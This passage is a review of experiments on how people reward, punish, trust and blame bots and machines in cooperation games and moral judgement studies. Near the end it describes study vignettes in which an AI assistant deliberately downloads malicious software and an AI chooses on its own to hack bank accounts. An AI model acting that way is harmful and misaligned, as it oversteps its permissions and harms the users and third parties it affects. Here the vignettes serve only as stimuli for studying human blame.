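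### What a good record is worth

In the eight choices where participants judged somebody else's conduct, they gave their token this often:

| What the recipient had done | Recipient is a person | Recipient is a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a person | 68% | 43% |
| Helped a bot | 63% | 43% |
| Refused to help a bot | 22% | 11% |
| Refused to help a person | 16% | 12% |

Conduct mattered more than being labelled a bot or a person. A helpful bot received help about twice as often as even the most leniently treated unhelpful person. Bots that had helped a person had a 43% chance of getting help, compared with 12% for bots that had refused. This gain of 31 percentage points was about 60% of the 52-point gain that people got for the same behavior.

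The bot label made the biggest difference when a player had behaved well. Participants favoured humans over bots by 25 points among players who had helped a person, but by only 4 points among those who had refused to. This fits the idea that people feel less obliged to reward a machine. However, so few participants gave to any unhelpful player that the second gap could not have been much larger.

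Participants also judged bots and people by different rules. Whom a bot had helped or refused did not affect its chance of getting help, so its record worked like a simple image score. But a person who had helped a bot got help 5 points less often than one who had helped a person, and a person who had refused a bot got help 6 points more often than one who had refused a person. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, found that people were also less willing to punish somebody for not sharing with a bot than with a person.

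Refusing a bot was therefore slightly more acceptable than refusing a person, but it was far from justified defection. These participants helped people who had refused a bot only a third as often as they helped people who had helped one.

Even a small discount can matter when the benefit of help is only twice its cost. A donor gives up one token, and a later reward is worth two, so helping pays only if it raises the chance of a reward by more than half. This is Nowak and Sigmund's condition, q > c/b, with the difference that a good deed makes to the donor's chances in place of q. The expected return on one token is:

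- 2 × (0.68 − 0.16) = 1.04 when a person helps a person;
- 2 × (0.63 − 0.22) = 0.82 when a person helps a bot;
- 2 × (0.43 − 0.12) = 0.62 when a bot helps a person.

Donors roughly broke even when they helped a person but lost about a fifth of a token when they helped a bot. A donor who cared only about her own earnings would therefore have had a reason to refuse bots, even though most observers gave her credit for helping one. A bot programmed to maximise its own tokens would have done better by refusing everyone. These figures assume a single human observer with one chance to reward the donor. If help were worth three times its cost, a donor would gain from helping a bot, because her return on a token would rise from 0.82 to 1.23.

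### Who receives the machine's earnings

Harrell and Traeger did not tell participants what would happen to the tokens that bots earned, so participants could reasonably have thought that a token given to a bot was wasted. Those who called a bot undeserving might have meant that it had no use for money, rather than that its good conduct did not count.

*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) shows how much it can matter where a machine's earnings go. The researchers reviewed the instructions of 160 experiments on cooperation with machines and found that 132 did not mention this. In their own experiment, 899 American participants repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of them better for the participant. Some played a dictator game, while others chose after their partner had made a move that could be kind or unkind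 to them.

| Who received the partner's earnings | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| A human partner | 30% |
| Another participant, through a machine | 24% |
| The machine's programmer | 24% |
| Participants were not told | 14% |
| The machine itself | 13% |
| Nobody | 9% |

When participants knew that a person would receive the machine's earnings, the gap between machine and human partners was about 60% smaller than when the instructions didn't say who would benefit. Participants who knew a person would benefit also returned a machine's kindness. This direct reciprocity disappeared when no person benefited or when the instructions didn't say.

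Some participants may have believed that the machine's earnings went to nobody because this made it easier to keep the money. Among those who were told nothing about the earnings, 42% thought that nobody received them. Von Schenk and colleagues then showed the same instructions to 150 people who had no choice to make, and only 18% of them thought so.

Harrell and Traeger argue that waste cannot fully explain their results, because people are less generous to a machine even when a person gets its earnings. The figures from von Schenk and colleagues support this, but they also suggest that waste could explain more than half of the discount. If so, a machine that buys or negotiates for a known owner might benefit more from a good record than these bots did. The discount for people who help bots might also shrink, because refusing a machine would then deprive a person of something. Neither experiment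 tested machines with both a good record and a person who gets their earnings, since von Schenk and colleagues did not give their machines a history with third parties.

### Other reasons for caution

The bots were also very simple. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people might be more generous to machines that can talk or show emotion. Wang and colleagues' results with fair GPT-4 agents make this plausible, though those agents had no individual records. Harrell and Traeger's participants all lived in the United States, and Karpus and colleagues found that Americans exploited a cooperative machine more readily than Japanese participants did.

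Deception is a smaller worry. Participants in one condition of the ring experiment wrongly believed that all the players were human, but people also gave less to bots in the second experiment, which involved no deception.

Participants in both experiments were assigned partners, but people outside the laboratory can often choose theirs. Harrell and Traeger warn that people might then build their reputations by helping only other people, and reward others for doing the same, which would leave bots to deal with each other. This would keep cooperation high within each group but do harm wherever people and machines need each other to get something done. Jiang (2025) let people choose between partners, some of them bots built on the language model GPT-4o. However, the players were anonymous and partners changed every round, so a bot could not earn a good reputation of its own.

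People may also meet the same machine many times, which allows direct reciprocity. Both of Harrell and Traeger's experiments ruled this out. In the experiment by Melamed and colleagues, participants ignored how a partner had treated others if that partner had already given them something. If people treat machines the same way, a machine's record with others would matter most to people who have not dealt with it before.

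### Children and a robot

A robot's record had a large effect in an experiment with children, though in this game trusting the robot could bring an immediate benefit. *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (Neto, Pires and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, which involved 131 children aged 8 to 10 at a state school in Western Europe. Each child first watched a small wheeled robot called Dash play a game with another child, then played the same game with the robot.

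Both players started with three LEGO bricks and could either play them all or keep them. If both played, each finished with five. A player who kept the bricks always finished with three, and one who played alone lost all three. Everyone's bricks went towards a shared tower. In the game that the child watched, the experimenters had told the other child to play, while the robot either played or refused. A researcher outside the room controlled the robot, which announced "I will play" and moved its bricks forward when it played.

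Of the children who watched the robot play, 81% then played with it, compared with 36% of those who watched it refuse. The analysis includes 116 children, 58 in each condition. It excludes 15 sessions in which the child who was supposed to play in the demonstration kept the bricks instead.

Neto and colleagues conclude that indirect reciprocity extends to children and robots. The children clearly used the robot's treatment of somebody else to decide how to treat it themselves. But the game is a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best choice for a player who expects the other to cooperate. Playing yields five bricks if the robot plays and none if it does not, so a child who only wants the most bricks should play if the robot is more than 60% likely to play. Seeing the robot play once is a good reason to expect it to play again, so such a child could cooperate without feeling that the robot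 has earned a reward.

In Harrell and Traeger's games, by contrast, people who gave to a bot never got anything back from it. Helpful bots did less well in these games than helpful people, whereas people in the studies Zhou and colleagues reviewed trusted machines about as much as they trusted people. A record may therefore help a machine more when people use it to predict what the machine will do than when they use it to decide what the machine deserves. The experiment with children cannot confirm this, because no child played with another child who had the same record as the robot.

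More than a third of the children trusted the robot after watching it refuse. Neto and colleagues suggest that the novelty of a robot may have encouraged them, or that some children thought it worth risking three bricks to gain two. Young children may also be generous to robots in general. *Young Children's Indiscriminate Helping Behavior Toward a Humanoid Robot* reports no evidence that three-year-olds help a robot more when it is friendlier or seems more autonomous, though that experiment did not test the robot's record.

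Neto and colleagues also asked whether a robot could learn that a good record benefits it. They simulated a robot that plays the LEGO game repeatedly, each time with a child who has just watched its previous game. A robot that always plays would meet a willing child 81% of the time and collect about 4 bricks a round (0.81 × 5), while one that always refuses would collect 3.

Learning this is hard because the robot's payoff depends on its previous move as well as its current one. If it has just refused, only 36% of children will play, so playing brings in 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 bricks on average. The robot can recover its reputation by accepting one bad round, but a simple learning algorithm may attribute the bad result to playing rather than to the earlier refusal.

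The researchers tried three standard algorithms for 2,000 rounds. Epsilon-greedy, which usually picks the action with the best average payoff so far and occasionally picks at random, played its bricks in about 95% of rounds. UCB1, which gives a bonus to actions it has tried less often, played them in 93%. Thompson sampling, which chooses using random draws from its current probability distribution for each action's payoff, played them in only 60%. The researchers had tuned the first two to cooperate as much as possible, so the comparison favours them.

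For epsilon-greedy, they also worked out when cooperation pays. If p is the share of children who play after seeing the robot play, q the share who play after seeing it refuse, and ε the chance that the robot picks at random, it needs

5 × [(1 − ε/2)p + (ε/2)q] > 3.

With ε at 1/128, the second term hardly matters, and p must be at least about 60%. The children in the experiment were at 81%. In a less trusting group, the same robot would learn to keep its bricks, and the children who saw it refuse would trust it even less. But the simulated children never change their habits, which Neto and colleagues based on a single choice by each real child. Children who met the same robot every day at school might soon treat it differently.

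## Punishment and trust when machines are involved

In Harrell and Traeger's experiments, an ungenerous player could at worst receive nothing. In many communities, onlookers can also make an offender worse off, for example by taking the time to report them to a moderator. Researchers call this third-party punishment when the offence did not harm the punisher. It gives people a second reason to help, but it is puzzling that anyone punishes, because the punisher alone makes the effort while everybody shares the benefit.

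### Why punishing can earn trust

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, argue that people who punish can make up their losses through their reputation. In their model, some people do best by cooperating when trusted, others do best by exploiting that trust, and nobody can see which type another person is. Trustworthy people tend to lose less on balance by punishing selfishness, because what makes it worthwhile to be trustworthy, such as grateful partners or leaders who reward good conduct, also tends to benefit people who prevent harm to others. Somebody who punishes is therefore more likely to be trustworthy than somebody who doesn't.

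Suppose punishing is cheap enough to be worthwhile for a share p of trustworthy people and a share r of exploitative ones. Let G be what a partner expects to gain from trustworthy strangers and L what she expects to lose to exploitative ones, each weighted by how common they are. Trusting a punisher then pays if

p/r > L/G.

If L is twice G, trusting a random stranger loses on average. But if punishing is worthwhile for 40% of trustworthy people and only 10% of exploitative ones, then p/r is 4 and a punisher is worth trusting.

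Jordan and colleagues also ran an experiment with people only. Partners trusted players who had punished a selfish act with 16 percentage points more of their money than players who had let it pass, and the punishers returned 8 points more of what they received. Helping was a much stronger signal. Players who had helped were trusted with 39 points more than those who had not, and they returned 25 points more. When players could both help and punish, punishing increased the share they were trusted with by only 4 points, and 30% of them punished, compared with 41% when they could only punish.

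A machine may not be able to earn trust by paying to punish. A bot loses nothing it cares about when it pays, so observers cannot use the cost to tell good bots from bad ones. They might still take the punishment as a clue to how someone programmed the bot.

### A society with four roles

In their 2023 paper, *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, Kinga Makovi and colleagues put bots into this game. Their five studies involved 7,917 people in the United States. The game has four roles:

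- The beneficiary starts with nothing and makes no decisions.
- The helper starts with some money and either splits it evenly with the beneficiary or keeps it all.
- The punisher sees what the helper did. If the helper kept everything, the punisher can give up a quarter of her own money to make the helper lose half of his.
- The trustor then meets either the helper or the punisher, knowing how that player behaved. She can send the player any part of her own money. The experimenters triple it, and the player decides how much to return.

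The trustor profits only if the other player returns more than a third of the tripled sum, so the amount she sends measures her trust. Each trustor decided how much to send if the player had followed the norm and how much if the player had broken it. The difference, as a percentage of her money, is the trust-gain. Helpers and punishers knew in advance that a trustor might see what they did.

The main experiment had 3,761 participants. The trustor was always a person. A bot filled at most one of the other three roles, and participants could identify it by the word "Bot" and a picture of a robot.

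| | All human | Bot as beneficiary | Bot as helper | Bot as punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% | – | – |
| Punishers who acted against a helper who kept everything | 48% | 27% | 42% | – |
| Helper's trust-gain, in points | 54 | 36 | 45 | – |
| Punisher's trust-gain, in points | 21 | 5 | 19 | 19 |

### When the bot needs help

Making the beneficiary a bot had the largest effect. People shared with a bot less often, and sharing increased trust in them by less. This was mainly because trustors were more lenient towards helpers who gave a bot nothing, sending them 27% of their money, compared with 14% for helpers who gave a person nothing. Helpers who shared received 63% if the beneficiary was a bot and 68% if it was a person, which is not a clear difference. Harrell and Traeger likewise found that people who refused a bot lost slightly less standing than people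 who refused a person.

Sharing costs a helper half of her money. If she keeps everything, she risks a fine of the same size, with a 48% chance if the beneficiary is a person and a 27% chance if it is a bot. The expected fine is therefore roughly 24% of her money with a person and 13.5% with a bot. If she cares only about money, sharing is worthwhile only if the extra trust it earns her makes up the difference, which is about 26% of her money with a person and 36.5% with a bot.

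Because the experimenters triple whatever the trustor sends, the trust a helper gains by sharing brings in 1.62 times the trustor's money when the beneficiary is a person and 1.08 times when it is a bot. If the helper returns none of it, sharing with a person is profitable when the trustor has at least 16% as much money as the helper, while sharing with a bot requires at least 34%. The helper's reputation therefore has to be worth about twice as much for sharing with a bot to be profitable as it does for sharing with a person.

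### When the bot helps or punishes

Bots that shared with a person gained 45 points in trust, 83% of what people gained for the same act. The corresponding figure in Harrell and Traeger's experiment was about 60%. The two experiments used different games, but the results fit the idea that people rely on a machine's record more to predict what it will do than to decide whether it deserves a reward.

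Trustors' own explanations are consistent with this. When the helper was a person, 8% of trustors said they wanted to reward sharing or punish selfishness, and 41% treated the helper's choice as a sign of what to expect. With a bot, these figures were 4% and 31%. The share who wanted to reward or punish therefore fell by half, while the share who used the helper's choice as a sign fell by only about a quarter.

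People punished bots that kept everything almost as often as they punished people who did, and gained almost as much trust by doing so. The gain was 19 points for punishing bots and 21 for punishing people. This difference is well within the margin of error, although Makovi's team write in their discussion that people gain less trust by punishing bots.

Bots that punished also gained 19 points, so trustors seem to have interpreted a bot's punishment much as they would a person's, even though a bot has no concern about money to overcome. But the estimate is imprecise, and the true gain could be as much as 8 points smaller than a human punisher's. Trustors were also wrong to infer anything from the bots' conduct, because the researchers had programmed the bots to choose at random whenever their choice affected a participant's earnings.

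A machine acting as the trustor might not give punishers any credit. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) reports a rerun of Jordan and colleagues' game with language-model agents. The agents trusted punishers more than non-punishers only when their designers had them explicitly model what their partner was like.

People's willingness to punish bots may not last either. *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (Eng and Yam, 2026) reports several experiments in which people punished machines for wrongdoing but got less of a sense of justice from it than from punishing a person. This may matter little for a single decision in an online study, but it could matter more in a community that relies on volunteers to report misbehaving bots month after month.

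People may also be less willing to punish an unfair person after a machine has treated them unfairly. On a conference poster, Zhang (2024) reports an experiment in which 499 participants first had to accept an unfair division of resources. They could then give up a reward to punish a different unfair player and reward a fair one. About 19% did so if a person had treated them unfairly, compared with 12% if an AI had. Zhang attributes the difference to people blaming an AI less. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), taking advice from an AI did not protect selfish decision-makers from punishment, and participants punished them about equally whether the advice came from an AI or a person.

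### A possible chain of effects

The four results for bot beneficiaries could be links in a chain:

1. People gain almost no trust by punishing somebody who gave a bot nothing (5 points instead of 21).
2. Potential punishers therefore have less reason to act, and fewer do (27% instead of 48%).
3. Helpers who keep everything then have less to fear, and they also lose less trust, so sharing earns them a smaller trust-gain (36 points instead of 54).
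4. With less to fear and less to gain, fewer helpers share with the bot (59% instead of 86%).

Makovi's team measured all four gaps but only inferred that each leads to the next. Helpers decided whether to share before anyone had punished or trusted them, so weak punishment could have reduced sharing only if helpers expected punishment to be weak.

Helpers' stated reasons support part of this account. When the beneficiary was human, 35% said they wanted to impress the trustor or get more money from her, compared with 30% when it was a bot. But they mentioned fear of punishment about equally often in both cases, which does not fit well with the idea that they shared less with bots because they expected less punishment.

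By far the largest change was in appeals to morality or other principles, which fell from 47% to 21%. This suggests a simpler explanation, that most people think nobody owes a bot much. If so, helpers would share less, punishers would act less and trustors would care less, without any of these causing the others. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could change one link at a time, for example by telling helpers that the punishers in their game are strict about bots.

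### Whether it matters that bots do not want money

The objection that money is wasted on a bot applies to these games too.

The researchers addressed this in a separate study of 299 people. After learning the rules of the game, participants rated their agreement with statements about bots and people on a scale with a midpoint of 50. They mostly disagreed that bots feel a need or desire for money (26), but tended to agree that bots behave as if they wanted it (65). Their answers were similar for likes on Twitter (33 and 68) and for avoiding bans on Wikipedia (30 and 64). Makovi's team concludes that money is a reasonable substitute for the things that people and bots exchange online.

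They also argue that people share with bots mainly to show other people that they are trustworthy, which would work whether or not the bot benefits. Confusion seems to have played little part, since fewer than 4% of the participants whose explanations they analysed appeared confused or sceptical about who they were playing with, and only one of 3,833 mentioned the experimenters' welfare in connection with a bot's.

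This only partly answers the objection. Believing that bots act as if they wanted money makes their behaviour easier to predict, but it gives people no reason to think that money benefits a bot. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people are much more generous to a machine when they know that a person will receive its earnings. Some of the 27-point drop in sharing could therefore reflect a reluctance to waste money.

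The idea that money is wasted on bots explains the rest of the pattern less well. Participants punished selfish bots about as often as selfish people, but they would have had little reason to fine bots if they thought money meant nothing to them. Sending money to a bot is also not a waste if the bot may return a profit.

### Telling people what others think is right

People may also treat bots differently because they are unsure what others expect of them. In a third study, 2,514 new participants imagined themselves as trustors. They said whether helpers ought to share, or punishers ought to punish, and guessed how many other participants agreed, with a bonus for accurate guesses. They consistently underestimated how many did.

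Participants who believed that more people shared the norm also placed more trust in players who followed it. For every 10 points of perceived agreement, the trust gain was about 2.6 points higher for helpers and 1.1 points higher for punishers. These figures control for participants' own views of what was right, their expectations of how players would behave, and their beliefs about who was a bot. They are still only correlations, and weak ones, since all these factors together explain less than a tenth of the variation in trust.

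Two experiments then tested whether telling trustors about the agreement changed how much they trusted helpers. Both messages were about sharing, not punishing, and referred to the same mix of people and bots that the trustor faced.

| | Trustors from the main experiment, a year later | New trustors, divided at random |
|---|---|---|
| What they read | 93% of participants in a similar study said helpers should share | A majority of participants in a similar study said helpers should share |
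| Trust-gain of bots that shared with people | Rose from 44 to 55 points | No clear change |
| Trust-gain of people who shared with bots | No clear change | Rose from 37 to 46 points |

In the main experiment, people who shared with people had a trust-gain of 54 points. Relative to that, the first message closed the whole gap for helpful bots, and the second closed about half the gap for people who helped bots. But each message worked in only one of the two situations, and the two experiments gave opposite results about which one.

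Disbelief may be part of the reason. The researchers used the 93% figure in all three versions of the game, although it was true only of the version without bots. Only 52% of trustors believed it when it was about people sharing with bots. Among those who did, the trust-gain for these helpers was 45 points, compared with 30 among those who did not. The vaguer message in the second experiment was true, and 74% believed it in the same situation.

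The researchers' main analysis leaves out everybody who read a message and did not believe it. People who readily believe that others want to help bots may already trust those who do. If so, dropping the sceptics from only one group can make a message look more effective than it was. When the researchers put the sceptics back into the analysis of the second experiment, the results pointed the same way but were no longer statistically significant.

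When the researchers combined both experiments, they found a positive effect for people who help bots, but the estimate for helpful bots was compatible with no effect. They urge caution with the combined results because the experiments may not have measured the same thing. They also showed the messages only to trustors, so it is unknown whether helpers would share more with bots if they heard that others approve.

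### Rewards and punishments in lasting groups

The players in those studies met only once. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the same people can reward and punish each other over many rounds. They put 1,988 Americans into groups of four to play 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each member received 20 tokens a round, and the experimenters multiplied the common pot by 1.6.

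Some participants were told that their three partners were people, and others that all three were machines, described as computer programs that make decisions. Every player was actually a person, so that a bot's way of playing could not affect the comparison.

A member who contributes all 20 tokens gets 8 back as her share of the pot, so contributing everything costs her 12. In some groups, members could pay 4 tokens after each round to give another member 12 or to take 12 away. One reward therefore covers the cost of contributing everything, and one punishment cancels the gain from contributing nothing. Giving a reward is itself a donation game in which the benefit is three times the cost, though members who stay together can also repay each other directly.

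The machine penalty, in tokens per round, depended on what members could see and do:

| What members could do after each round | Machine penalty in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each member gave | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See this and give rewards | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See this and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See this and do either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

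When participants saw only the group's total contributions, they gave about 3 tokens less, or 16% of what they had, to supposed machines than to humans. A visible record of each member's contributions did not remove this gap. Allowing only rewards or only punishments raised contributions with both kinds of partner but left the gap in place. There was no clear gap when members could use both.

Greater cooperation with machines explains only part of why the penalty disappeared. Participants with supposed machines gave 1.8 tokens more in groups that had both tools than in groups that had only one, while participants with human partners gave 1 token less. The decrease with human partners was not statistically significant, but taken at face value it accounts for more than a third of the narrowing. The confidence interval also allows for a remaining penalty of up to 2.3 tokens, so the experiment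 does not show that the two kinds of group were equal.

Participants in other groups, who saw only the total, read that one or two of their partners were machines and the rest were people. They contributed as much as participants in groups described as all human. Mutzner and colleagues also found no penalty in mixed groups.

### Why it took both

Makovi and colleagues looked for an explanation after seeing the results, so their account is exploratory. How often members rewarded and punished does not seem to explain the results. Members rewarded human partners at 73% of opportunities when rewards were the only tool, and at 46% when they could also punish. With supposed machines the rates were lower, at 47% and 31%, but fell in much the same way. Punishment was rare throughout, at 2% to 4% of opportunities.

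In groups that could only reward, participants who thought their partners were human kept their contributions steady after being rewarded, while those who thought their partners were machines contributed less after two or three rewards, as if to test whether the machines would go on rewarding them. This resembles the readiness to exploit cooperative machines that Karpus and colleagues found among Americans. The difference disappeared when punishment was also possible. The threat of punishment apparently discouraged people from testing the machines, even though hardly anyone carried it out.

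On this account, rewards give people a reason to contribute, and the threat of punishment deters them from testing how little they can contribute. A statistical test of the pattern supports this explanation, but the researchers chose the test after noticing the pattern in the same data. They also ran the conditions at different times, with the first groups playing months before the rest, instead of randomly assigning participants within a single period.

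Makovi and colleagues recommend rewards alone where people cannot tell who is a machine, as is often the case on social media, because adding punishment brings no benefit between people and can cause resentment. They suggest combining rewards and punishment where it is important that people treat machines exactly as they treat each other. Equal treatment may also be possible without sanctions, since Wang and colleagues found that fair GPT-4 agents drew about as much cooperation as people did when there were none.

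The results could also change with the rules of the game, since Makovi and colleagues tested only one set of costs and payoffs. *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Rand, 2026) describes a study that varied 14 features of such games across 360 versions, with 7,100 human participants. Depending on the version, allowing punishment raised the group's welfare by as much as 43% or lowered it by as much as 44%. Whether players could communicate mattered most.

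Real machines may also use punishment differently from the people who stood in for them. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a public goods game among language-model agents. In the human comparison experiment, the option to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the agents, the same option lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the model, and the agents often punished the wrong players. If such agents could punish people, the threat of punishment might no longer fall mainly on those who contribute too little.

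## How people judge machines and talk about them

Observers have to judge an act before it can change anyone's reputation. Standard assessment rules leave out the actor's intention. Real observers do consider it, but they seem to give it less weight when the actor is a machine.

### Intentions and outcomes

The main evidence comes from *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021), in which 5,904 Americans were given short stories to judge. Each story had two versions, identical except that a person acted in one and a machine in the other. Between 150 and 200 people rated each version, and nobody saw both.

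In one story, a tsunami is heading for a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half of them for certain or try to save everyone, with a 50% chance of success. The politician or algorithm tries to save everyone but fails, and many people die. Participants rated how wrong the decision was on a scale from 0 (extremely right) to 1 (extremely wrong), with 0.5 meaning neither. The politician's average rating was below 0.5 and the algorithm's was above it, so on average people approved of the politician and disapproved of the algorithm for the same choice and result, although they thought both had acted about equally intentionally. Ratings also fell on opposite sides of 0.5 when a human driver or a driverless car swerved to avoid a falling tree and seriously injured a pedestrian.

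Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They suggest that when the gamble fails, the politician gets credit for trying to do the right thing, while the algorithm just looks defective. But participants also rated the politician much more highly than the algorithm when the gamble succeeded and everyone survived.

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, repeated part of this work with 625 people in Britain and mostly found smaller differences in the same direction. They estimated how the perceived wrongness of an act (W) depends on how harmful (H) and how intentional (I) people think it is, all on scales from 0 to 1:

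- for people, W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI;
- for machines, W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI.

At the extremes of the scales, these equations predict the following ratings:

| | Done by a person | Done by a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Great harm, no intention | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| No harm, full intention | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Great harm, full intention | 0.96 | 0.91 |

People judge a machine more harshly than a person for an accident, but less harshly for a harmless act done on purpose. Intention adds about 60% as much to how wrong they judge a machine's act to be as it does for a person's. Machines are therefore "judged by outcomes" in the sense that intention counts for less, though it still counts.

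The equations account for about half of the variation in judgements of people but only about a quarter in judgements of machines. Hidalgo and colleagues, who used the same kind of model, call one of its assumptions "heroic" because ratings of harm and intention depend on whether a person or a machine acted. Judgements also depend on the kind of wrongdoing. Participants in the Hidalgo study judged people more harshly than machines for discriminating in hiring or admissions, and gave people more credit for correcting such bias.

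The difference also shrinks when a machine seems better able to plan and act for itself. When Zhang and colleagues changed a few words in their description of the machine to suggest this, the average gap between the two equations fell from about 0.07 to 0.03. Describing the machine as able to feel had no consistent effect. People may therefore judge an agent that visibly makes plans more like they judge each other, though this study used only written descriptions.

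### When a machine refuses to help

This could be a problem for a machine that acts as a discriminator. Suppose Ben is known for never helping anyone, and a machine refuses to help him. Under simple standing or stern judging, a person who did this would keep their good name. But if observers consider only what the machine did, they are using image scoring, and the machine loses its good name. It could then receive much less help, since Harrell and Traeger's participants rarely gave to bots that had refused somebody. Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, include this kind of judgement in a model of mixed populations.

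However, the stories do not test justified defection. They measure whether people think an act was intentional, but a justified refusal is always intentional, so what matters is the motive. Someone could accept that a machine refused Ben on purpose and still doubt that it did so because of his record.

The closest evidence comes from Harrell and Traeger, who found that observers considered whom a person had helped or refused but ignored this when judging a bot. However, the recipients in that comparison differed in whether they were people or bots, not in whether their reputations were good or bad.

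The machine's disadvantage may also be small, because the experiments Milinski reviews suggest that people get little credit for justified defection either. To measure the disadvantage, researchers would have to show observers a person and a machine refusing to help the same known cheat, and compare how much help each then gets.

### From one machine to all of them

When a machine behaves badly, other machines may lose standing too. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested this in *The AI Double Standard*, using two experiments with about 1,400 Americans in total. Some participants read about an office assistant, either a human or an AI, who downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. The damage disrupted the work of the assistant's colleagues, many of whom were scolded for it. Other participants read that the assistant followed normal procedure. Everyone then rated,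 from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of the same kind were to act immorally.

| Group that participants rated | After normal conduct | After misconduct | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

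In the first experiment, misconduct damaged the reputation of both AI and human assistants, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. In the second, where the assistant had a name and the groups were much broader, one AI's misconduct lowered people's opinion of all AIs, but one person's misconduct made no clear difference to their opinion of humanity. Opinion of AIs in general fell about 40% as much as opinion of the AI that had misbehaved.

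Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. They suggest that people see AIs as very similar to one another but know from experience how varied humans are. AIs lost more standing than humans did, but they started with more, and even after the misconduct participants thought AIs in general less likely to act immorally than humans in general.

One AI's misconduct also made participants think that AIs in general deserved less moral concern. The average rating fell from 4.28 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale, while the corresponding change for humans was not significant. This could make people less willing to help a machine, since Harrell and Traeger found that people gave less to recipients they considered undeserving. Manoli and colleagues did not test whether one machine's good conduct improves the standing of the rest.

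People also generalise from a machine's mistakes. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants, many of whom read adapted versions of real news stories. In one story, the state of Arkansas cuts a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32 because of a decision by either an algorithm or an employee. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm or employee was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the employee. The gap was about the same in a sample matched to the US population and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

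These three studies did not include a group who read about no failure, so participants might already have expected more mistakes from algorithms. Two later studies make this less likely. In the first, Longoni and colleagues told everyone that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate, and the gap remained (5.44 against 4.77). Participants also thought algorithms were more alike than employees were, which statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap. In the second, telling participants that the algorithms or employees doing this work had little in common eliminated the gap.

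Generalising from one machine to another can be reasonable, especially between copies of the same program. But Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies build their own systems or buy them from various suppliers, so one agency's algorithm may reveal little about another's.

When people generalise like this, they weaken a machine's incentive to help. Suppose observers give a weight s to a machine's own record and the remaining weight to the average record of all machines. If there are many machines, one act hardly changes the average, so refusing to help costs a machine only s × q × b in lost help. Nowak and Sigmund's condition then becomes

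s × q > c/b.

When help is worth twice what the helper gives up and players know each other's records three-quarters of the time, a machine earns more by helping only if s is above two-thirds. Nobody has measured s, and the calculation considers only each machine's own earnings. A company that owned most of the machines would also benefit from a better average.

### Dividing the blame

A machine's conduct can also affect the reputation of the people behind it. In three of the stories Hidalgo and colleagues used, a company publishes an offensive advertisement designed by either a human marketer or an AI. Participants placed more of the responsibility on the company when an AI had designed it. It seems to be harder for managers to blame a machine for a failure than to blame an employee.

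How people divide blame between a machine and its user depends on how much the user decided. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had about 160 people in Britain and the United States judge stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts. Participants rated the AI and the user separately, from 0 to 100, so the two scores did not have to add up to 100.

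| What the user did | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 47 | 87 |
| Told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 74 | 50 |
| Set neither the goal nor the method | 73 | 49 |

The biggest change came when the AI chose the method itself. Whether it also chose the goal made almost no difference. Users still got about 50 points of blame when the AI decided everything, so handing decisions to a machine only partly protected their reputation.

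If people divide blame for a refusal in the same way, an owner who orders a machine to refuse somebody will take most of the blame. An owner who only tells it to earn as much as possible may keep a better reputation, even if the machine then refuses everyone. Unlike refusing a favour, hacking is a crime, so people could divide blame quite differently in a donation game.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. Participants consistently saw the human as a greater cause of the harm than the AI, even when both did the same thing. When another version mentioned the AI's developer, participants saw the developer as an important cause too, and attributed less of the harm to the user but no less to the AI.

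Fewer people blame the machine when the question is about legal fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. In one case, a scammer clones a woman's voice from her online videos to fake a kidnapping. After some training in what counts as fault, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it, and only 36% assigned any to the AI.

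The researchers then told all the participants that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Participants moved some of the AI's share to the company, but often moved some to the user or the victim. This happened in between 27% and 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The range is too wide to show how common the shift is, but the finding suggests that when people cannot hold a machine responsible, they may blame somebody who did little wrong, including the person the machine harmed.

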